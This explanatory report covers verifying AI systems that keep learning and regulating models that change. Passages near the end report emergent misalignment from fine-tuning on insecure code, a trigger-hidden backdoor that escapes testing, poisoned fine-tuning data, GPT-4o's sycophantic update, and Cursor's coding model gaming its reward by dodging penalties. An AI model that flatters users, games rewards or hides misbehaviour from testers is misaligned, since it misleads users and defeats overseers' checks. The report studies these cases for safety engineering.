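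Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world as such a system. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check covered only faults in the program, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Similarly, driverless cars come with no proof that they won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money.

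Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that a sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects on the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect model, someone would also have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail.

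Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software testing tool, points out in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that someone who proves safety in a world model still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. The gap in a definition in the vancomycin proof supports this worry on a small scale.

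One of Omohundro's replies to Dickson is that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineers have good formal models of materials, fluids and circuits. This answers the complaint that science lacks the rules, but it does little to solve the problem of the DNA machine, because knowing the laws that govern every atom in a body doesn't make it possible to measure the atoms or compute what they will do.

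A more persuasive reply is that people can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify existing ones. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from hostile AI, using software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets and designs that come with proofs. A small trusted program could then check a proof from an untrusted AI system. Some of the proposed guarantees are correspondingly narrow. Guaranteeing that a DNA machine can't make any of certain listed pathogens requires a comparison with the list, not a simulation of the human body. The guarantee doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list.

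This kind of guarantee is better suited to protecting a system from outside interference than to preventing the system from causing harm. An engineer can specify which commands a server accepts and prove that it refuses all others. To prove that an agent will never cause damage elsewhere, the engineer would have to describe everything outside the agent that could break. Claude's use of URL shorteners is a small example of what such a description could miss.

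Omohundro also relied on a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026. They now do, so finding a proof is much less of an obstacle than it was when the dispute began. Progress on the world model has been slower. The 2026 closed-loop competition reused all 12 benchmarks from the previous year, and the tools solved essentially the same ones as before.

The largest public programme in this area is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million effort at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that Dalrymple designed. It now puts more emphasis on tools that help people write and check models and specifications, and expects general-purpose AI to do more of the proving. Its intended uses, chosen with the same limits in mind, include running electricity grids and planning clinical trials, where engineers or doctors already have mathematical models and records of how well those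 models have predicted events.

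## Keeping a guarantee valid while the system goes on learning

The guarantees for cars and aircraft in the previous section depended on a network's weights staying fixed once it is in use. Some systems keep training after release, so each update puts an unverified network into use. The single-weight model that ended training at w = 1.25 met a specification requiring w · x to be at most 1.5 for every x between 0 and 1. If it goes on learning and sees the example with answer 3 once more, the usual update rule moves w to 2.125, which breaks the specification even though the proof for w = 1.25 is still correct.

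### Why each update reopens the proof

How much of a proof an update affects depends on how the system stores what it has learned. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) describes an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with numerical rewards. The simplest such controller keeps a table with a value for each action in each state, where a state combines the car's speed, the engine speed and the gear. One update changes the values for one state, so a checker can examine only that state, for example to confirm that the controller still won't shift down from first gear. If the property held before learning began and every change preserves it, it holds after any number of changes.

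A neural network uses the same weights for every input instead of storing a separate entry for each state, so an update based on one example can change its outputs for all the others. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) contrast this with ordinary software, where a revision often affects only a small part of a large program and a verifier can focus on that part.

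Even with a table, some requirements are hard to recheck. The gearbox must keep the engine below 6,000 revolutions per minute, and checking this requires predicting how a shift will change the engine's speed. If the controller learned to predict this from its own driving, its prediction could be wrong on a steep hill it has never climbed.

### How a learner changes its own data

A system that learns from use influences its own training data, because its actions determine which situations it meets. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. It finds a rarely used shortcut that seems to offer a higher reward. The robot's learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the training data include no examples of the forklifts that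 drive there.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut on one trip in 1,000 and collides with something on a tenth of those trips. It then collides on 0.01 per cent of all trips, which might pass a test. After an update it takes the shortcut on 40 per cent of trips, and the collision rate rises to 4 per cent, although the robot drives through the shortcut exactly as before. The system itself caused this distribution shift. An assessor who had assumed that no situation would become more than ten times as common would have expected a collision rate of at most 0.1 per cent, a fortieth of the actual rate.

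Reinforcement learning also needs exploration. The gearbox controller usually picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random to see if it is better. Less exploration makes the car more predictable but can severely limit what the controller learns.

### What an algorithm can decide in principle

Splitting the problem into cases will always determine whether a fixed ReLU network satisfies a linear property over a bounded region of inputs, though it may take too long to be practical.

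Verifying a learner with finite memory is also decidable, provided that it receives one of finitely many possible inputs at each step. The algorithm starts from the current weights, computes the result of every possible update, and repeats this for each new setting until it finds no more. It has then checked every setting the system could ever reach. But a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^416,000 possible settings, a number with more than 125,000 digits. The ranges of weights used to bound a single training run avoid this enumeration, but they tend to grow with every step.

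No algorithm can decide, for every learner with unbounded memory, whether it will ever violate its specification. Suppose a learner can store as many notes as it likes and its update rule can carry out any computation. An engineer could have it run an arbitrary program, one step per update, and make it produce a forbidden output only if the program stops. An algorithm that could decide whether each such learner ever violates its specification could therefore also decide whether any program eventually stops, which Turing's 1936 work rules out. A search can still find a violation if there is one, but when it has found none so far, there may be no point at which it can stop and declare the system safe.

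This result rules out a single method that works for all learners, but it doesn't stop engineers from proving that a particular learner is safe. They can choose a design that makes the proof easy, such as one that rejects any update outside an approved range. They can also limit the claim to the next 1,000 updates, which leaves finitely many cases to check if each update has finitely many possible results. People who verify conventional control software already work this way. Fulton and Platzer point out in *Safe AI for CPS* that safety is undecidable for arbitrary programs that control physical machines, so developers combine automatic proof tools with manual work to prove useful properties of particular machines.

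### Four ways to handle updates

Engineers have four main ways to keep a guarantee while a system changes. They can also combine them.

| Procedure | What it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze and verify each release | A verifier that finishes before the release is due | A counterexample or "unknown" before release |
| Reuse parts of the old proof | A new network similar to the old one | Verification is no faster than starting again, or slower |
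| Allow only updates inside a proven margin | A calculation of how far the weights may move | The system can't learn what it needs to |
| Learn behind a verified shield | An accurate model of the environment | The shield intervenes more often, or reality departs from the model |

In the first and simplest approach, the developer trains a copy of the network out of service, freezes it, verifies it and only then replaces the old version. An error shows up before anyone is at risk. This is practical for small networks. The 186 collision-avoidance tasks in the 2025 competition had a limit of 116 seconds each, so checking all of them one after another takes at most six hours, and a developer could release a new version every day. That is too slow for a controller that has to adapt within minutes, for instance to a worn brake.

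### Reusing an old proof

Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that speeds up repeated verification. When a verifier splits a problem into cases, the splits form a tree, and most of the effort goes into discovering which splits help. IVAN stores the tree from the old network, removes the splits that achieved little and starts verifying the new network from the rest. In an illustrative example, IVAN needs three bounding calculations, compared with nine for verification from scratch.

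The tree only guides the search. IVAN still recomputes the bounds for the new network in every remaining case, so an unsuitable tree slows the search but can't produce a false proof.

The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. These updates came from rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits, which changes a network only slightly. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting again. With changes of 10 per cent, it was at most 1.05 times as fast, and on two of the five networks reusing the old tree made verification take nearly 1.5 and about 1.75 times as long. Reuse therefore helps most with minor adjustments and may not help at all when a network has learned something substantial.

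In 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues improved on this in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* by first checking the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On 1,445 test problems, their method was clearly faster when the updated network violated the property, because the verifier could stop at the first counterexample. When the property was true, the verifier still had to cover every case, and the method did about as well as IVAN. The method is therefore useful for a developer who expects many bad updates and wants to reject them quickly.

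Old proofs can also help when the weights stay the same but the specification changes, for example because engineers add new conditions to the environment model. A verifier can save a box of values at a layer inside the network for which it has already proved the property. If a later query leads only to values inside that box, the proof is complete and the verifier skips the remaining layers.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) works out when this saves time. For example, if a seven-layer network has a saved box after the second layer, a match saves five-sevenths of the calculation for that query. If creating and searching the boxes adds 10 per cent to the work, verification becomes about 1.5 times as fast when 60 per cent of queries match, but slightly slower when only 10 per cent do. A box that covers many different queries has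 to be large, and large boxes give loose bounds, so for some networks no box is both general enough to match and tight enough to prove anything. The paper's tool predicts the match rate from a few samples and turns reuse off where it won't help. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using boxes.

Better tools may raise these figures, but probably only up to a limit. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) points to related problems, such as keeping track of a changing graph, where in the worst case a general update can force an algorithm to redo much of its work.

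### Updates inside a proven margin

A developer can also calculate in advance how far the weights may move. Suppose a system gives each input x a score w · x, where x and the weights w are lists of numbers, and the specification requires that the score never be negative. Every allowed input has a length of at most 10. A verifier has proved that the score is always at least 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. Each update adds to w a list of numbers u with a length of at most 0.001.

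The change in the score is u · x, which can't be larger than the length of u times the length of x:

0.001 × 10 = 0.01

In the worst case, every update lowers the score of the same input by 0.01. After 50 updates the score is still at least 0, so the proof still holds, but the 51st update could break the property.

Limiting the number of updates is needlessly strict, because updates rarely all point the same way. The property holds as long as the current weights are within 0.05 of the verified ones, regardless of the updates in between. If the updates pointed in independent random directions, about 2,500 of them would typically be needed to move the weights that far. A program can measure the distance after each update and shorten any update that would take the weights beyond 0.05.

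When the margin runs low, the developer can verify a snapshot of the current weights while learning continues. If verification takes as long as 20 updates, it must begin by the 30th update so that the old proof holds until the new one is ready. If the snapshot also has a margin of 0.5, the 20 updates made in the meantime use up at most 0.2 of it, so at least 30 more are safe.

Ugare and colleagues proved a similar rule for the last layer of a deeper network, where x is the previous layer's output. Earlier layers are harder because later weights can magnify a change. If the score is 100 × w · x, a single update of 0.001 can change it by 1, twice the margin in the example. With many layers these effects multiply, and the guarantee may allow only tiny changes to early weights.

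*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the largest box around the current weights, with a separate width for each weight, in which interval bounds still prove that the model meets its specification. After every update, the training program moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. The guarantee therefore holds for any training method and any data, including a malicious dataset.

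In their experiments, the guarantee was that average accuracy on an old task would stay above a stated level. They estimate that average from a sample and subtract an allowance for chance. With N test examples and 95 per cent confidence, it is:

√(ln 20 / 2N)

For 10,000 examples this is about 1.2 percentage points. Strictly, the examples should not be used to choose the box, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't test the best of 20 seeds on the data used to pick it. The result also bounds only an average, so a collision-avoidance network could keep its certified accuracy while losing its ability to handle head-on approaches.

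Safety margins can leave too little room to learn. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise some handwritten digits, then had to learn others while keeping its weights inside the box, and its accuracy on the new digits was 20 per cent. When the program had a few examples of the next task in advance, it could make the box wide for the weights that mattered for that task, and accuracy rose to 73 per cent. But a developer often doesn't know what a system will have to learn next.

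Interval bounds also loosen with depth, so early layers may end up almost frozen. For larger models, the experiments updated only a final linear layer. One set trained a small hate-speech classifier on text representations from OpenAI and other companies. Its certificates gave useful lower limits on accuracy but covered only the classifier, not the language models underneath.

### Margins for systems that act

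A guarantee about average accuracy isn't enough for a system that acts, because updating the system changes which situations it meets. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this problem by listing every state in which at least one action is dangerous and requiring the system to choose a safe action in all of them, regardless of how often each state occurs.

For each of these states, the network assigns a probability to every action and takes the most probable one. Suppose three actions are safe. If their probabilities add up to more than three-quarters, at least one of them is above a quarter and every dangerous action's probability is below a quarter, so the network must choose a safe action. The program searches for a box of weights in which this condition holds in every listed state, and keeps the weights inside that box during all later training.

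One test used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. The agent learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. Each method had ten runs. After ordinary training on the new map, the agent crossed the old one safely in only 10 per cent of runs. A common method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60 per cent, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100 per cent. With all three methods, the agent learned to reach the goal on the new map every time, so the guarantee did not reduce performance there. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task.

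The proof covers only the old map, so an agent that moves permanently to a lake with new holes needs a new list of dangerous actions and a new certificate. The method also requires a finite set of states, someone who can label the dangerous actions, and a system that never picks actions at random once deployed. A grid meets these requirements, but a city street doesn't have a finite set of states.

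### Learning behind a shield

A shield is a runtime monitor that blocks unsafe actions before they take effect. The learning system can change in any way without invalidating the guarantee, because the proof is about the actions the shield lets through and doesn't depend on the weights.

Fulton and Platzer explain how to derive one from a proof about a car approaching an obstacle. The car may accelerate or brake. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 8, and gets a new command every half second. Wind or a slope may change its acceleration by up to 1 in either direction. If it accelerates now, it could cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second before it can start to brake. Stopping then takes up to:

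21.5² / (2 × 7) = 33.0 metres

The shield therefore allows acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 43.4 metres away. At 40 metres the learner has to brake, whatever action its weights produce. Exploration is also safe, as long as the model of the car is right, because the shield checks random actions too.

The guarantee holds only if the car moves as the equations predict. A second monitor compares each observed movement with the equations. On ice, where the brakes achieve much less than 8, it would detect the mismatch, but possibly too late for the car to stop. In the algorithm Fulton and Platzer describe, the shield then lets the learner try any action, because the proof no longer covers the "safe" ones. A refined version rewards the learner for returning to situations that fit the model. This worked quickly in experiments, but it is not guaranteed to work.

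Another design switches to a fallback controller, an idea Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, in this case the learner, runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over before the machine leaves the region from which the simple one can recover. This restricts the learner less than checking every action does, but engineers have to know that region, which again requires a model of the machine.

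Anisimov and colleagues point out that a learner may forget how to behave safely without anyone noticing, because the shield goes on correcting it and no accident happens. An operator should therefore record how often the shield intervenes. If it blocked one action in 10,000 last month and blocks one in 50 now, the learner depends on it much more, and any gap in the shield is more dangerous.

Delgrange objects that shields need an accurate model of the dangers or full knowledge of how the environment works, and that neither is available in open-ended settings. Under the proposed alternative, the system keeps all the models that fit its experience so far and accepts an update only if it is an improvement under all of them. This would deal with the warehouse shortcut, because some of the models would include forklifts there. The method needs a lot of data, and so far it works mainly for small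 problems whose states can be listed in a table.

For language-model agents, the most dependable shields restrict what the software around the model can do. If an agent has no permission to send email, updating its weights will not give it that permission. A shield against harmful advice is much harder to verify because it requires a definition of harm, which nobody has been able to write.

### Small updates with wide effects

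The margin calculation worked because of a proven limit on how much an update could change any answer. Large language models have no useful limit of this kind, and experiments show that training on a narrow subject can change behaviour on many others.

The insecure-code effect that Schreiber and Goldstein studied first appeared in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that were not disclosed to the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a chosen set of questions on unrelated matters, such as its wishes or its views on people. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the same insecure code was for a security class, so a check of the code alone could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from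 the harmless one.

They also trained a version that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger would not have revealed the misbehavior.

Other data have similar effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Correcting the model's internal activity lowered the rate only to between 21 and 24 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein's mixed results showed that the effect isn't universal.

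The damage from an update is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour varied widely between test questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. This might eventually let developers focus their tests where an update is likely to do damage. For now, a short list of test questions can easily miss that damage.

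A developer also can't assume that mixing in good data makes an update safer. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), a study of small models, Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect alone can become harmful once clean, contrasting data is added.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

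OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The company thought the new reward had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had limited flattery.

The update had passed automated tests, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured roughly what the new reward had trained the model to produce. OpenAI later said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking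 a release, even when other results were good, and would add tests for sycophancy.

### Products that learn from their users

Some products now update much more often. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, described its procedure in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). The company turns users' reactions to the work of its coding model, Composer, into rewards, trains a new version and can release it about five hours after the last. Cursor still freezes and checks each version before release, but it uses a set of programming tests to look for significant declines instead of a proof.

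The model repeatedly learned to exploit the way Cursor collected its data. At first Cursor discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool command. The model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing much less and changed the reward. In both cases the model's behaviour determined which data reached the next round of training, just as the delivery robot's route determines what it learns about the warehouse.

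Frequent releases also give errors more chances to get through. A release every five hours adds up to about 1,750 a year. If each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 83 per cent. To keep the yearly chance below 5 per cent, the chance per release would have to be about 0.003 per cent. The amount of testing needed to support a figure that low can be calculated from the earlier formula for clean runs.

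Recommendation systems can change faster still. In 2022, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, described Monolith, a system that learns from users' clicks and puts parts of the updated model into service every minute. No existing verifier could check such a large model within a minute, so operators have to rely on monitoring its results. A minute of bad video recommendations usually does little harm, which is a reasonable argument for accepting weaker checks there than in a car.

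Most of these products depend on being able to return to an earlier version. That worked for GPT-4o because the fault was obvious within days and OpenAI knew which update had caused it. If a fault develops gradually over hundreds of updates, there may be no single update that caused it, and the saved copies from recent weeks may all have it. Restoring old weights also doesn't remove the data that the faulty model helped produce, so the next round of training may bring the fault back unless the developer finds and discards those data.

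## How regulators and standards bodies handle models that change

Going back to an earlier version helps only after a bad update has reached users. Regulators would rather stop the update beforehand, but for most AI systems nobody can prove that each new version is safe, and no agency has the staff to examine every update from scratch. Regulators have three main options:

- Approve one locked model. The developer shows that this model is acceptable and needs a new approval before changing its weights.
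- Approve a plan of permitted changes. The developer shows that the first model is acceptable and that its way of retraining and testing will stop bad successors.
- Leave each release to the developer and require audits, monitoring and incident reports. The developer shows that it follows its own rules and would notice if something went wrong.

Aviation authorities stay close to locking, American medical regulators accept plans, and oversight of the largest AI developers relies mostly on audits and reports.

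### The case for locking and the case against

A locked model in use has the same weights that passed the tests, so if it misreads a scan, investigators can rerun it on that scan. Doctors can also learn its weaknesses and allow for them. Retraining may change those weaknesses without changing the average score. Jordan's training runs had almost the same accuracy but disagreed about many individual images.

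Patient populations change even when a medical model doesn't. Suppose a program that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis flags 90 per cent of patients who have the disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have tuberculosis, half of the flagged patients are ill. If the share of ill patients falls to 2 per cent, only about 15 per cent of the flagged patients are ill, and a doctor who trusts the flags as much as before will order many unnecessary treatments.

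Medical models can become less accurate after they are deployed. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, followed models that predicted kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals for nine years. The models still ranked patients correctly by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. Sudden changes can be worse. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020 because Covid-19 had changed its patients so much that the system kept raising false alarms.

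The kidney study supports small, planned corrections more strongly than unrestricted retraining. A developer can correct an overestimated risk by rescaling the output, without changing how patients are ranked.

### Approving a plan of changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software retrained every month, this could mean twelve applications a year. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, first proposed an alternative in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Under this alternative, the maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again.

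The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the contents. The guidance isn't legally binding, though the law behind it is, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether software or people will put them into effect.
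2. A modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.

The protocol contains most of the evidence. In it, the maker has to explain how it will collect new data, establish the right answers and keep the test data out of training. The maker also states which parts of the model retraining may alter and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data. It fixes the tests, statistical methods and pass marks in advance, and describes how users will learn about an update and how it will monitor the results. If a new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the version.

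This amounts to approving a procedure that discards every failing model, with statistical tests in place of a proof.

The agency wants plans to contain only a few changes, all specific enough to test. It will consider plans in which software updates itself, but treats these as more complex and suggests clear limits on what the updates can do. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the agency can seize. If the agency isn't satisfied with a plan, it can still authorise the device without the plan.

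Such plans are now common enough to have their own product category. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) classified software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and comes with a change plan. According to the eCFR, the online collection of US federal regulations, its makers must describe the algorithms and their limitations, document the training data, including important groups of patients, and report tests on independent data.

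One recent example is GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+, which outlines organs on scans for planning radiotherapy. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports its clearance in August. "Self-updating" can be misleading for products with change plans, because a plan may equally cover updates that the maker's staff train, test and release by hand.

Other countries may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. Regulation of devices built on generative AI is less settled, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor them.

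### Passing the test every month

Small losses in performance can add up over a series of updates, even if each update looks acceptable. Suppose the maker of the tuberculosis program may release any version whose sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is at most 2 percentage points below that of the previous version. After twelve monthly updates, sensitivity could have fallen from 90 to 66 per cent without breaking the rule. The FDA therefore asks for a comparison with the original device as well as with the latest version. If the 2-point limit were measured from the original, no version could fall below 88 per cent.

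A similar rule applies to the many competing devices that reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new one must match the version that preceded any changes under that plan, unless the agency has since cleared the changed version in another application.

Testing against a limit takes a lot of data. Suppose a new version flags 90 per cent of n test patients who have tuberculosis. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its true sensitivity is above 88 per cent, the maker needs roughly:

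1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) ≤ 0.02

This gives n = 609. To keep testing separate from choosing between versions, the maker should ideally find 609 new patients each month, or about 7,300 a year, whereas testing a locked model takes only one set of 609.

Testing more versions also raises the chance that a bad one will pass. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If twelve such versions come up for release in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent. The maker could bring this down to 5 per cent by dividing the allowed error for each test by twelve, as in the correction for picking the best of several seeds, but would then need about 1,570 patients a month.

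The guidance lets a maker repeat a failed test if the maker finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is sensible if somebody loaded the wrong images, but an assessor should ask how many tests the maker ran.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation authorities have been much more cautious, because the reliability they require is impractical to demonstrate by testing alone. For large aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash must have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. By the formula for clean runs, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require 10,000 aircraft to fly day and night for 34 years without such a failure, and the test would have to start again after any change to the model.

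Engineers certify ordinary flight software mainly on evidence of how it was written and checked. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which doesn't work for a neural network's weights. To fill this gap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance in its guidance on machine learning. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate and shows that the data are complete and representative of them. The developer also records the training process, tests the trained model on separate data, and tests it again in the form that will run on the aircraft, because the two versions can differ.

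EASA also expects an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is, for example when some training examples change or have wrong labels. This requirement comes closer than most rules to covering every model that a training procedure could produce, but such an analysis is much weaker than a proof.

The guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, so learning in flight falls outside it. A manufacturer can still train a new version on the ground, but that version is a change to the aircraft's design and needs approval as a major change if it could appreciably affect airworthiness.

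EASA is now turning this guidance into formal rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, including systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation.

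The industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, also deals with models whose training is finished before they enter service. The committee began work in 2019. By August 2025 it had published a statement of concerns and a list of terms, and it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

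EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's programme, lists a separate, later report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. Until then, a controller that keeps learning by trial and error in flight has no obvious route to certification.

### The EU's rules on modification

The European Union's AI Act covers many industries. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Three provisions deal with systems that change afterwards.

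Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

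Under the third provision, Article 15(4), providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The tuberculosis program could easily develop such a loop if clinics sent only flagged patients for a laboratory test and recorded everyone else as healthy. The tenth of ill patients whom the program misses would then enter the next training set labeled healthy, and retraining would teach the program to miss similar patients.

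Monitoring based on these records wouldn't reveal the problem. The records include only the tuberculosis cases that the program flagged, so its measured sensitivity would be 100 per cent. To find the true figure, clinics would have to test some unflagged patients too.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives some companies a reason to lock their models.

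### One diagnostic model under both sets of rules

Suppose the maker of the tuberculosis program wants to sell it in the United States and the EU and retrain it every month. Its American change plan and its European documentation both cover retraining on new X-rays from adult patients and adding X-ray machines that meet stated specifications, and both set a minimum sensitivity of 88 per cent. The table shows which changes would need a new review.

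| Change | United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining as planned, with every test passed | No new application | No new assessment |
| A new X-ray machine that meets the specifications and gives equivalent results | No new application | No new assessment |
| A different laboratory test for confirming cases | New application | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
| A version with a sensitivity of 85 per cent | Not allowed under the plan | Outside the planned changes, so a new assessment if compliance suffers |
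| Use on children | New application | New assessment, because the purpose changes |
| Predicting who will develop tuberculosis later | New application | New assessment, because the purpose changes |

In the United States, the FDA's guidance uses hypothetical cases to show when a retrained model needs a new application. In one, a company retrains a ventilator program for a group of patients named in its plan, but has to establish the right answers by a different method than it had described. The company needs a new application even though the plan included the change. In another, a retrained patient monitor unexpectedly learns to predict a crisis before it begins. The company can't advertise the new ability without a new application, because nobody had agreed on how to test it.

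The European answers are less certain. The exception in Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn, which the Act's preamble describes as adapting automatically, so a model that staff retrain at headquarters may not qualify. The general definition in Article 3(23) should still lead to much the same result, because the provider planned and assessed the retraining from the start.

The exception also doesn't override the EU's separate law on medical devices. Under that law, the body that certified a device generally has to approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. A monthly update could therefore pass under the AI Act and still need approval under the medical device law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the medical device law, so this division may change.

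The United States and Europe also differ in who decides what counts as a planned change. The FDA reviews each American plan itself. In Europe, an independent certifying body usually assesses medical devices, but providers assess their own systems for most of the other high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment. A provider that describes its future changes vaguely might therefore avoid a new assessment until an authority investigates.

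### What frontier developers have to do after an update

No agency authorises each version of the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers publish safety frameworks that state when they will repeat their own assessments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2024 called for a new assessment when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 covers new models, significant changes in how people can use an existing one, and smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable.

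These triggers all concern what a model can do or how people can use it. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would probably not have set any of them off, because it changed the model's behavior without making the model much more capable. The same is true of the fine-tuning that made models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

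Annual audits happen on a fixed schedule, regardless of when the developer releases new versions. A company that updated its models as often as Cursor does would release about 1,750 versions between two audits. No auditor could examine them all, so the audit would have to focus on how the company decides what to release. The auditor could pick some releases at random and check whether the company followed its own rules for each. Like spot checks of training runs, this would probably catch frequent violations but miss a single bad release.

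### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

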